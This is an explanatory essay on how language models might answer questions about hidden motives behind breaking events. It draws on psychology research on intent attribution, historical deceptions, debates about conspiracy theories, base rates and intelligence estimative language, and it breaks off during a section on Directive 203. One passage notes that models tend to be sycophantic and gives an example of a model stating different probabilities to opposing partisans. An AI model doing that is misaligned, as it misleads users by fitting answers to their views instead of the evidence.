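# How language models should answer questions about hidden motives behind breaking events

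## What does a question about a hidden motive ask?

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to explain the news. Some of their questions concern a hidden motive, one that someone allegedly has but does not admit. Suppose a president closes a border crossing three weeks before an election, and the president's office explains that a smuggling gang was using it. That evening, someone asks a chatbot, "Why did the president really close the border?" The user wants to know the motive, the aim or consideration that moved the president to act, and the word "really" suggests that the user doubts it was the same as the stated reason.

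A minority of people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,166 US adults in August 2026 for its *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), and 3% said they often get news this way, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share who do so at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15%, as Haner noted in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026). Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year before, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The share is 17% among the youngest adults, 16% among the very left-wing and 15% among the very right-wing.

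In a 2025 poll that Mediaite covered in *Overhyped?*, 1% of US adults said they turn first to a chatbot when news breaks, compared with 36% who go to a news organisation they prefer. People seem to come to chatbots afterwards, for explanation. Among people who use chatbots for news, the Reuters Institute found that the most common use is asking follow-up questions and the most common motivation is wanting more depth or explanation (42% each). "Why did they really do it?" is a question of this kind, although these figures do not separate questions about motives from other follow-ups. Many more people come across AI-written answers without looking for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57% of survey respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer or summary in the past week, with search engines a main source.

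### Four questions in one

The question about the border looks like a single question and contains four:

1. What happened, and who did it?
2. Was it deliberate?
3. What did the actor mean to achieve?
4. Was the stated reason a pretext?

None of these questions has an obvious answer on the first evening. A provincial commander may have shut the crossing alone, and the president's office may have claimed the decision afterwards. Or the president may have signed a general order on customs inspections, and nobody noticed that this crossing lacked the staff to carry them out. If the president did intend the closure, the aim could have been to stop smugglers, look firm before the vote, or pressure the neighbouring country. A pretext is a reason the speaker gives in place of the actor's real one, so anyone who calls the smuggling story a pretext is making a claim about the president's office as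 well as the president.

Evidence that settles one of these matters usually leaves the next one open. Suppose a journalist obtains the signed order to close the crossing. It shows who closed the crossing and that the closure was no accident, but it contains nothing about votes. Suppose a memo then turns up in which a campaign adviser predicts a four-point gain in the polls. Somebody near the president was thinking about the election, but we still don't know whether the president read the memo or would have left the crossing open without it. A president who did want the votes may also have believed the police reports about smuggling. In that case the stated reason was incomplete, which is a less serious charge than pretext.

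Inferring a hidden motive from a false stated reason is just as shaky. If reporters visit the crossing and find no trace of a gang, the stated reason was based on a falsehood. But the president may have believed there was a gang, in which case the office told the truth about the motive even though it was wrong about the smuggling.

Anyone who says "the president shut the border to win votes and made up the smugglers" answers all four questions at once, and the whole account is true only if all four answers are right. As an invented example, the probability might be 95% that the president gave the order; 90%, if so, that the president meant to close this crossing; 60%, if both are true, that the aim was to win votes; and 70%, if all of that is true, that the smuggling story was a pretext. The probability of the whole account is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70, or about 36%, so at least one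 part is probably wrong even though each step is more likely than not given the steps before it.

### Motive, cause, justification and benefit

Questions about motives are difficult partly because "why" can mean several things. *Reasons for Action*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason favours or justifies an action. A motivating reason is one that the person acting takes to favour the action, and acts on. An explanatory reason helps to explain the action, whether or not it justified the action or motivated anyone. The entry's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing, since she is faithful. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is that he believes in it. One could also name Iago's deceit as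 an earlier cause, which would explain a great deal about the murder without adding anything to Othello's motives.

People arguing about politics confuse justifications, causes and motives all the time. Whether closing the crossing was good policy is a question of justification, which two economists could debate without knowing anything about the president's state of mind. Yet people tend to infer a bad motive if they think the closure was unjustified and a good one if they approve of it. People also mistake causes for motives. A tax rise on cigarettes at home might have made smuggling profitable and led, by several steps, to the closure, but it would not follow that cigarettes were the president's reason for closing the border.

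The benefit that follows from an action is also distinct from the motive for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which may be both its justification and the government's motive. Or the government may have acted because, or "in part because", several of its members held shares in a low-sugar competitor. The shares could go up in either case, so an observer cannot infer the government's motive from a rise in their price.

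Asking "who benefits?" is a weak way to establish a motive because large events benefit many people, most of whom had no hand in them. A motive also depends on what the actor expected beforehand, whereas benefits become visible afterwards. Most importantly, a benefit is evidence for one explanation only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under its rival. Suppose that closing a border to win votes lifts a president's ratings 80% of the time, and that closing one to stop smugglers lifts them 60% of the time, because voters like firmness whatever its purpose. A rise in the ratings then favours the electoral explanation by 4 to 3. Somebody who had thought the two explanations equally probable should now give the electoral one a probability of about 57%. That is a reason to look further at the president's campaign, but it doesn't settle the question. Proof that the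 president had ordered polling on the closure in advance, and had dropped a similar plan when it polled badly, would be much stronger evidence of an electoral motive.

### Mixed motives, many authors and self-ignorance

Leaders often have several motives for a decision. In the sugar tax example, the phrase "in part because" leaves room for the government to care about both obesity and its members' shares. One way to sort out the president's motives is to ask whether the president would have closed the crossing if there had been no election, and whether the president would have closed it if there had been no smugglers. If the answer to both is yes, either motive was enough, and the request for "the real reason" has no single correct reply. If the answer to both is no, the president would not have acted on either motive alone. In both cases, a chatbot that names one motive as the real one misleads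 the user, even though that motive is genuine.

A question about a government's motive is also ambiguous because a government is many people. Suppose a cabinet of nine approved the closure by six to three. Two of the six wanted to stop smuggling, two wanted to win the election, and two wanted to put pressure on the neighbouring country. No single aim motivated a majority, even of those six. "The government's motive" might then mean the president's motive, the argument that persuaded the last doubtful minister, or the purpose stated in the official paper. These can differ, and a user who asks why "they" did it hasn't said which one they mean. The spokesperson who announces the decision may not have attended any of the meetings, so if the announcement turns out to be false, the spokesperson may have repeated in good faith what a colleague told them.

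The president, too, may be mistaken about their own reasons. The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review of experiments in which psychologists altered people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In one, Zimbardo and colleagues gave volunteers painful electric shocks during a learning task and asked them to go through it again. They told some volunteers that the research was very important and others, in effect, that the experimenter was curious. The volunteers given the weaker reason learned better the second time and showed weaker skin responses to the shocks, as though they had decided the shocks were not so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain than the others. In another experiment, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them shifted towards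 the view in the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and noticed no change.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behavior often do not observe its causes, but pick a cause that seems plausible. They get it right when the true cause is both conspicuous and plausible, and otherwise tend to miss it. Critics replied that the two psychologists had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and urged researchers to study when people have access to their reasons instead of whether they do. A laboratory task also differs from a decision of state, which people argue over for days and document. The experiments therefore don't justify assuming that leaders generally misunderstand themselves. But they do raise the possibility that an explanation is sincere and wrong. The president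 may sincerely say the reason was smuggling when the coming election tipped the decision without the president noticing. A sincere denial, or even a private diary, is then good evidence of what the president believed but weaker evidence of what tipped the decision.

### Why breaking events are harder, and what calibration asks for

All these problems would trouble a historian fifty years later with the archives open, but they are harder to solve for a breaking event, one so recent that reporters are still establishing the basic facts. On the evening of the closure, there may be little evidence beyond the office's statement, the opposition's reply and some video of queuing lorries. The president and a few aides know most about the motive, but they also have the most to gain from a flattering account, while the rival party and the neighbouring government have an interest in an unflattering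 one. Early reports also contain errors. If a news agency gets the hour of the order wrong, it may place the order before the police report on smuggling when it came after, and any inference about pretext based on that sequence loses its support. A chatbot that searches the web that night finds the same few reports, many of them copied from each other, so ten articles may all rest on one anonymous aide.

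With evidence like this, an honest answer has to express uncertainty. The standard for doing so is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how things turn out. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about motives and gives each a probability of 70%. If about 70 prove true, the model is calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only 50 do, and underconfident if 90 do. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single 70% claim that proves false doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make an answer useful. If 40 out of every 100 suspected pretexts were real, a model that replied "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone tell one case from another. Intelligence analysts separate the probability of a claim, which they call its likelihood, from their analytic confidence, which is the strength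 of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

The person asking can pull the answer away from the evidence. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six commercial chatbots, points out that real users often misremember names, run events together or take a contested premise as given. "Why did the president invent the smugglers?" is a loaded question because it assumes that he invented them and asks only why. Language models also tend to be sycophantic, fitting their answers to what the user seems to believe or want. Given the same evidence, a sycophantic model might tell one of the president's opponents that an electoral motive is 80% probable and tell a supporter that it is 30% probable.

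## When is it reasonable to suspect a hidden motive?

Whether it is reasonable to doubt the president's stated reason for closing the border depends on how well people read each other's intentions and how often those in power hide theirs. Psychologists have mostly found that people read intentions poorly. Historians have documented some major deceptions by those in power, but nobody has a good count of them.

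### Reading intent into ambiguous acts

In 2008 the psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that people at first assume every act, even catching a cold, is deliberate, and need some effort to conclude that it was an accident. Psychologists call this the intentionality bias. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) asked whether people who lean towards seeing intent are also drawn to conspiracy theories, which attribute events to a group's secret plan and so leave little room for accidents.

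The psychologists used 12 of Rosset's sentences, such as "She kicked the dog", each describing something a person might do on purpose or by accident. In the main study, 102 psychology students wrote down what they pictured on reading each sentence. They were asked whether the act was deliberate only afterwards, to avoid suggesting the idea. The students also rated 15 conspiracist statements, for instance that someone is suppressing technology that would harm existing industries. The 86 students in the final analysis saw intent in about 7.5 of the 12 sentences on average, and those who saw more intent agreed slightly more with the conspiracist statements. The correlation was .22, which means that differences on one measure account for about 5% of the differences on the other.

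Brotherton and French also expected this bias to explain an older finding that people who ascribe feelings and intentions to animals, machines or the wind tend to believe more conspiracy theories. The correlation was .39 among 83 students in their own first study. In their third study, of 86 people, those who humanised objects more were no more likely to see intent in the sentences, so the bias could not explain the link. Both habits predicted conspiracist belief separately, and humanising objects was by far the stronger predictor.

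*Someone is pulling the strings* (Douglas, Sutton and colleagues, 2016) reports two similar studies, with 202 and 330 people, which also found that those who humanise objects believe more conspiracy theories. In the first study, participants also watched a 90-second cartoon of moving triangles and a circle, and rated how purposeful the shapes seemed. The researchers meant the cartoon and the questionnaire to measure the same tendency, but scores on the two hardly correlated (.11), so "seeing intent everywhere" may be several different habits.

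These studies are all correlational, so they cannot show what causes what. Someone may picture a deliberate kick because they already think plotters run the world, or a third trait may produce both tendencies. Brotherton and French acknowledge this, call for experiments, and mention a failed attempt to replicate Rosset's results. A deeper limit is that the sentences describe invented events, so there is no true answer about whether the kick was deliberate. A student who pictures a deliberate kick has made no mistake, and the studies cannot show whether people who lean towards intent are wrong more often than people who lean towards accident.

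Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which participants read about a harmful diversion of water, looked briefly at an itemised list of the damage and estimated the total. Those who believed the diversion was accidental guessed $2,753 on average, close to the true $2,862, while those who believed it was deliberate guessed $5,120, nearly 80% too much. People also tend to look for big causes behind big events, so suspicion could reinforce itself by making the harm seem greater, which would then seem to call for a more sinister explanation.

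### Our love, their hatred

Political questions add a second problem, because the person asking usually has a side. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) asked people in two conflicts to explain their own side's aggression and their rival's. American Democrats and Republicans rated how much compassion for fellow members and hatred of opponents drove a party into conflict. Israelis and Palestinians said why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The average ratings were as follows.

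| Who answered | Scale | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 US partisans | 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 1 to 4 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 1 to 4 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Each group attributed its own aggression more to love than to hate, and its rival's aggression to the reverse. The gap in Palestinians' ratings of themselves was tiny but statistically significant. In a fourth study, of 498 more Israelis, those who most favoured hatred as the explanation for Palestinian violence were somewhat less willing to negotiate and more inclined to think that Palestinians cannot change. The study was again correlational, so the reluctance to negotiate may have come before the belief about hatred.

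The fifth study was an experiment with 331 US partisans, half of whom could win a $12 bonus for judging the other party's motives accurately. Without the bonus, people rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89 on the seven-point scale. The bonus reversed the order, to 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love. Such a large effect from a small bonus suggests that people do not fully believe the worst things they say about their opponents, or have not thought very hard before saying them.

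The bonus may not have brought anyone closer to the truth. Waytz and colleagues had told participants that their answers would be compared with those of the opposing party, so the bonus rewarded people for predicting how their opponents describe themselves, and opponents may flatter themselves too. The researchers use "bias" to mean a tendency in the answers, not an error. Each side's view of its rival clashes with the rival's view of itself, so somebody is mistaken, but we can't tell from the ratings who is. The researchers tested the bonus only on Americans and warn that it might have less effect in a violent conflict.

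The asymmetry has held up in later work. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found it in two new samples of 635 and 641 US partisans, and again three months later among the 500 people from the second sample who remained in the analysis. Hughes and Stewart collected the data in 2018 and 2019 and did not preregister their plans. Partisans who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but their view of their own party was no different. A survey cannot establish that fear causes the harsher judgements, but if it does, a frightening event is a particularly bad time to ask people about their opponents' motives.

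A model that always preferred the charitable explanation would sometimes be wrong, because rivals do sometimes act out of hatred. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015), Weisel and Böhm gave football fans money that they could keep, spend to help their own group or spend at the expense of another. They matched the fans with supporters of the same club, an ordinary opponent or a historic rival, and then did the same with supporters of political parties. Earlier research had found that people in such games mostly want to help their own side. This study found that hatred could also matter, depending on how strong the enmity was, whether the conflict was a moral one, and whether hurting the rivals meant harming them outright or only denying them a benefit.

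Discussing a rival's intentions with advisers may not make leaders less biased. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on tendencies that can push foreign policy towards conflict, including the intentionality bias, in this case a readiness to see hostile intent in a military incident. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals, and more diverse groups did no better. In another experiment, Kertzer and coauthors found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less when new information arrived. Resolve is not the same as motive, but if the pattern carries over, a cabinet that decides on the first night that an incident was deliberate may be slow to change its mind.

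The usual advice is to consider the other side's perspective. Abbe (2026), writing about competition between the United States and China, agrees that this is necessary but warns that it has biases of its own. American observers tend to project their own way of thinking, Chinese observers tend to see an adversary, and the exercise can make a conflict worse. Even with hindsight, scholars can seldom check whether anyone judged a rival's thinking correctly. The psychology therefore justifies distrusting one's own quick judgements about motives, especially opponents' motives, but it cannot establish how often suspicion of the powerful is correct.

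### Watergate and the Gulf of Tonkin

On 17 June 1972, police arrested five men inside the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building in Washington. President Richard Nixon's press secretary called it a third-rate burglary. Six days after the arrests, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to ask the FBI to limit its investigation. The stated reason was national security, but the purpose was to keep investigators away from Nixon's re-election campaign. The public learned this two years later, after the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over White House tapes, and he resigned within days.

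In the first week after the Watergate break-in, a careful observer had good reason to be suspicious, because one of the burglars was the security coordinator of Nixon's re-election committee. But that was not enough to be certain about the president's role. Someone who announced that Nixon was directing a cover-up would have turned out to be right, but the evidence at the time also fitted several other explanations. The tapes later established why Nixon wanted the FBI held back, but historians still disagree about what the burglars were after.

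The Gulf of Tonkin incident is more complicated. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*. Two days later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson announced retaliatory air strikes, and on 7 August Congress authorised the use of force with only two votes against.

The second attack almost certainly never took place. Within hours, the commander at sea had warned that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), later examined the intercepted messages Washington had relied on, in a study the agency declassified in 2005. He judged that the analysts' first misreading was an honest mistake, but that officers then left out the intercepts that contradicted it. At the time, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara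 told senators that the navy knew nothing of South Vietnamese raids on the North Vietnamese coast, which were part of a covert programme the United States supported.

So the government gave a false reason for the strikes, and some officials concealed things. Yet Johnson may well have believed on the first evening that the attack had happened. A critic who said at once that the president had invented it to start a war would have been right that the official account was false, but perhaps wrong about almost everything else. The two cases show that hidden motives and official deceit are possible even in a country with a free press. But they are famous because they were exceptionally large and because investigators eventually obtained the records, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

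### Should conspiracy theories be judged as a class?

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s over what these cases imply. "Particularists" think people must judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, as they would any other theory. "Generalists" think conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class. The dispute matters for chatbots because they have talked some people out of conspiracy beliefs in experiments, and this helps people only if the beliefs were false.

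The particularists' best argument is Charles Pigden's point that history is full of plots, including coups, assassinations, secret treaties and Watergate. If a conspiracy theory is just a theory that some people conspired, then everyone who knows any history believes many of them. If we made it a rule to disbelieve such theories, we would have to reject well-established facts, and any official with something to hide would benefit. M R. X. Dentith, in *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), likewise argues that a conspiracy can be the best explanation of an event, and that we can find out when it is only by examining the evidence.

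Quassim Cassam replies, in *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), that Pigden's definition misses what people mean by the term, since nobody calls the standard history of Watergate a conspiracy theory. Cassam reserves the name, capitalized, for theories that are speculative, contrary to the obvious explanation and typically the work of amateurs, and that serve to spread a political ideology. Such theories are very unlikely to be true. Particularists answer that Cassam has built this conclusion into his definition. That does little harm when a theory is decades old and experts have examined it repeatedly. But on the evening of the border closure, every explanation is speculative, including the respectable ones, and nobody can tell whether a suspicion fits Cassam's definition until someone has investigated it.

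In 2009, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule gave a different argument for being suspicious of conspiracy theories in general. They argued that powerful people find it hard to keep large secrets for long in an open society with a free press and independent courts. They accept that some conspiracy theories have proved true, but think that many believers have too few sources, most of them bad, and that their beliefs are reasonable given the little they have heard. The best reply is that secrets come out because people who suspect something investigate. The free press and independent courts would have done much less to expose Watergate if reporters and judges had treated the suspicions about it as a symptom of poor information.

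Brian Keeley, in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), takes a position between the camps. He finds no test that separates good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance, but argues that bad ones become less credible over time. As years pass without confirmation, a believer must suppose that more and more journalists, officials and scientists are lying or have been fooled, until there is almost no one left to trust. A particularist may reply that distrusting one agency on one subject need not lead to such broad distrust. Keeley's argument doesn't help in the first hours after an event, because too little time has passed for a lack of confirmation to count against a theory.

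Cassam's description and Keeley's test both work best on theories that have been around for a while. For a breaking event, the particularists have the better case that calling a suspicion a "conspiracy theory" doesn't show whether it is reasonable. But their advice to examine the evidence is incomplete when there is hardly any. The answer then depends mostly on how plausible the suspicion was to begin with.

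### Which cases count as comparable?

That starting point is the base rate, which is how often something is true in comparable cases, and it depends heavily on which cases one compares. The border closure is a government decision, and most government decisions are routine. It is also a security measure taken shortly before an election, an act whose official explanation the opposition disputes, and the subject of a rumour on social media. Official explanations could be pretexts much more often in some of these groups than in others.

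The choice of base rate can matter more than the evidence. Suppose a reporter discovers that the president's campaign had tested slogans about the border, which is three times as likely if the smuggling story was a pretext as if it was not. Two people who agree on all of this can still reach opposite conclusions. Someone who started from a base rate of 5% should now put the probability of a pretext at about 14%, while someone who started from 40% should put it at about 67%.

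A narrower group of cases resembles the event more closely but contains fewer examples. If a country has closed a border before an election four times, and two of the closures were pretexts, the resulting 50% is nearly useless because the sample is so small. A model might sensibly use two or three comparison groups and report how far apart their base rates are. It should also choose the groups by facts known before anyone formed an opinion. An analyst who compares a new closure only with famous lies has already assumed that it is a pretext.

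The records of past conspiracies are skewed. Historians know about the ones that failed or leaked, while the successful ones look like ordinary decisions in the archives, so a count of known cases is too low. But a base rate drawn from memory is too high, because people remember Watergate and forget the thousands of official explanations that were true and dull. In 2016, David Robert Grimes estimated the chance that any one participant exposes a plot at roughly four in a million per year, a figure chosen to favour the plotters. At that rate, a plot involving a thousand people would have a more than 99% chance of staying secret for a year. But Grimes had to work from a handful of secrets that had come out, so his figure is a rough guess about the ones that had not.

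A hidden motive also differs from a conspiracy. The president can conceal an electoral motive just by keeping quiet about it, without accomplices, meetings or forged documents, so the argument that large secrets leak has little bearing on it. A model that answers "conspiracies are rare" when a user asks whether a politician was thinking about the polls is using the wrong comparison group.

### The outages of November 2026

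*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, lists a run of technology failures in the United States that tested all of this. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and office services failed. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA did on 17 November.

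Many people concluded that the failures must be connected. Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, reports that one senator said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if they were not. More than half of the posts about the Chase outage linked it to other failures. A monitoring firm attributed about 30% of the conspiracist posts to suspected bots, but bots were also common in the rest of the conversation. For one outage, suspected bots wrote 34% of the conspiracist posts and 27% of the others. Speculation about the Microsoft failure nearly tripled on its second day, when users still lacked a clear explanation. Matthews (2026), in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*, quotes a prominent supporter of the president who accused the government of lying about a coordinated attack without offering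 evidence for the accusation.

Chance produces clusters of outages more often than people expect. If 100 large organisations each had one newsworthy outage a year, at random and independently, there would be slightly fewer than two a week on average. Yet roughly one week in 70 would have six or more, and a given year would have about an even chance of including at least one such week. The real figures are unknown, but Sabin reports data from the tracking site Downdetector that also suggest the cluster was less remarkable than it seemed. The week had more outages than any other in the previous 12 months, but over a longer period its total was "far from unprecedented". Reporters also look for more failures once two or three are in the news, and a slow network at the NSA might have attracted little notice in a quieter month.

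The organisations gave separate, fairly mundane explanations. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and Chase blamed a software bug. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that officials attributed the grounded flights to workers who had flooded an older system with data while replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable at an FAA site in Arkansas. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. They all had reasons to play down an attack, so their denials are not proof. But a cover-up would have required a government and several unrelated companies to tell the same story, and no one has produced evidence of one. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, still described the outages on 3 December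 as something other than attacks.

There was nevertheless another kind of connection. AI tools had been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations were hurrying to repair them before hackers could exploit them. Urgent repairs can break things. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this had happened at the NSA, where some systems did not come back up properly after repairs to the programming language PHP. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Both statements can be true, because installing security repairs is a normal part of maintenance, though a suspicious reader could take the difference for a slip in a cover story. The explanation doesn't cover every case. The FAA was replacing cables, and Microsoft had begun its fix months before the October warning about PHP and did not say what the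 fix was for.

The question of whether the outages were connected therefore had no single answer. There was no evidence of a common attacker and some evidence of a common pressure to make repairs, but several of the failures probably had nothing to do with either. Real attacks were also happening. Researchers found malicious code in scripts from the software company Optimizely associated with 178 organisations, according to Matthews, although nobody had shown that it caused the outages. The Associated Press' first version of its story, from 19 November, opened with email failures, banking delays and grounded flights. The update of 25 November added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, which an anonymous source had confirmed the day before. Nobody had tied that attack to the outages either, but a chatbot relying on the first version would have had no information about it.

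## How do intelligence analysts judge intent and express uncertainty?

Intelligence analysts answer questions much like the one about the border crossing. They may have a few hours to explain why a foreign leader has moved troops or expelled an ambassador. The evidence is incomplete, some of it may be deceptive, and the reader has to act on the answer. Agencies have written rules for this work, and psychologists have tested some of the methods.

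Most evidence about intent comes from an actor's public statements, actions that require some sacrifice, capabilities, and private statements. Political scientists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it. The president's office can announce a campaign against smugglers whatever its real aim, so the announcement does little to show which explanation is right.

An action is a costly signal if it uses up resources the actor can't recover or limits the actor's later choices. The idea is that few people will give up much to keep up a pretence. But an action helps distinguish two explanations only if the actor would lose more by it under one than under the other. Closing the crossing loses customs revenue whether the president wants to stop smugglers or win votes, so the loss alone is little evidence of either motive. Keeping it closed for a year after the election,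 with no more votes to win, would be better evidence that smuggling mattered.

Capabilities limit what an actor can be planning, so a country with no navy is not about to invade an island. Capabilities are much weaker evidence of what the actor wants, since a country that doubles its army may be planning an attack or fearing one. Private records, such as minutes, diaries and intercepted calls, are often the best evidence because the speakers have less reason to perform for outsiders. But officials write minutes with their superiors and future historians in mind, and the records seldom become public until years later.

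### Carter, Reagan and Chamberlain

The political scientist Yarhi-Milo studied which kinds of evidence governments use to judge an adversary's intentions. Her 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, compares how leaders and intelligence agencies made these judgments in three periods, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and on interviews with former officials. By intentions she means a state's long-term plans to keep or change the international order, which she distinguishes from the motives behind those plans, so her findings bear on motives only indirectly.

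President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 hopeful about the Soviet Union. The next year, Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw this as part of a larger Soviet plan, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were exploiting an opportunity. Carter grew more suspicious but stayed closer to Vance's view until December 1979, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. He then said that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. The shock was partly personal, because six months earlier he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and come away believing that they understood each other. But Vance thought the Soviets had invaded mainly for defensive reasons.

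Ronald Reagan's opinion moved the other way. He began his second term in 1985 convinced that the Soviet Union wanted to expand, and ended it calling Mikhail Gorbachev a friend. Gorbachev had made major concessions, including withdrawing from Afghanistan and signing a treaty that required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States. But Reagan also repeatedly cited the impression Gorbachev had made on him at four summits. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had much less contact with Soviet leaders, knew of the same concessions and did not change his mind, even after leaving office.

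The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Adolf Hitler in September 1938, when Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain then wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He kept believing that Hitler's aims were limited until German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia the following March. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in eastern Europe. Much of his evidence came from German speeches, broadcasts and Hitler's own writings, which someone who trusted only costly signals would have ignored.

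The intelligence agencies judged intent mostly by counting weapons. Under Carter, the American agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected more Soviet aggression. In the 1980s, the American agencies overestimated those forces, treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics, and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had. Britain's military chiefs estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo argues that agencies rely on what they know best, and they can count tanks year after year. She also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then used those predictions as evidence of Soviet intentions.

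Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right, which would require knowing what the Soviet and German leaders intended. Reagan and Chamberlain both trusted the impressions they formed of the other leader in person, and Reagan's judgement is now viewed far more favourably. One success therefore shows very little about whether the method is reliable. All three cases also involve democracies judging undemocratic rivals, and Britain's military chiefs were not responsible for political intelligence. The clearest pattern is that colleagues with access to the same facts disagreed, largely in line with their prior beliefs.

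### From "serious possibility" to the Iraq estimate

Analysts have to tell readers how sure to be of a judgement, but analysts who agree on a phrase may mean different odds by it. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind that estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a colleague at the State Department asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had about 65% in mind. He then asked the others who had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

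Kent proposed a table that defined "probable", for example, as 75%, give or take about 12 points, but many analysts kept using the words without the numbers. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, began putting percentages in some of its reports in January 1976 to show how probable each judgement was. It added a letter, A, B or C, for the analyst's confidence in the sources. Two of DIA's directors in the 1970s, Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, thought that analysts could use numbers if weather forecasters could.

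After the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers of one series and received 128 replies. A majority liked the percentages and found that the figures increased their trust in the judgements, but few liked the letters. In July, DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in that series. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years more in some form.

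Marchio found no definitive explanation for why it ended, but the main sponsors had left by then. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for explicit scales, even though the interviewees admitted that words such as "probably" meant different things to different people. Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look precise. One of them later blamed poor training and a failure to track which judgements had proved accurate. The survey didn't check accuracy either, so nobody learned whether the percentages were well calibrated. It measured whether readers liked the numbers, and only 17% of them replied.

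The best-known failure came in October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq. In a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They had low confidence in their judgements about Saddam Hussein's intentions, including when he would use such weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

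A National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024) lists the Iraq estimate among several that used confidence language without explaining it, so readers could not work out what "high confidence" was based on. Marchio recounts that an official commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgements or the assumptions behind them. Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors was weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it seemed, because a government might also obstruct inspectors to hide its weakness. Saddam later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering how weak Iraq was, which may or may not have been true.

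### Directive 203

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress required the intelligence agencies to express uncertainty properly and to submit their work for review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued standards in 2007 and replaced them with *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive sets out what an analyst's report must contain, and its most famous rule ties probability words to numbers. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms, and ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

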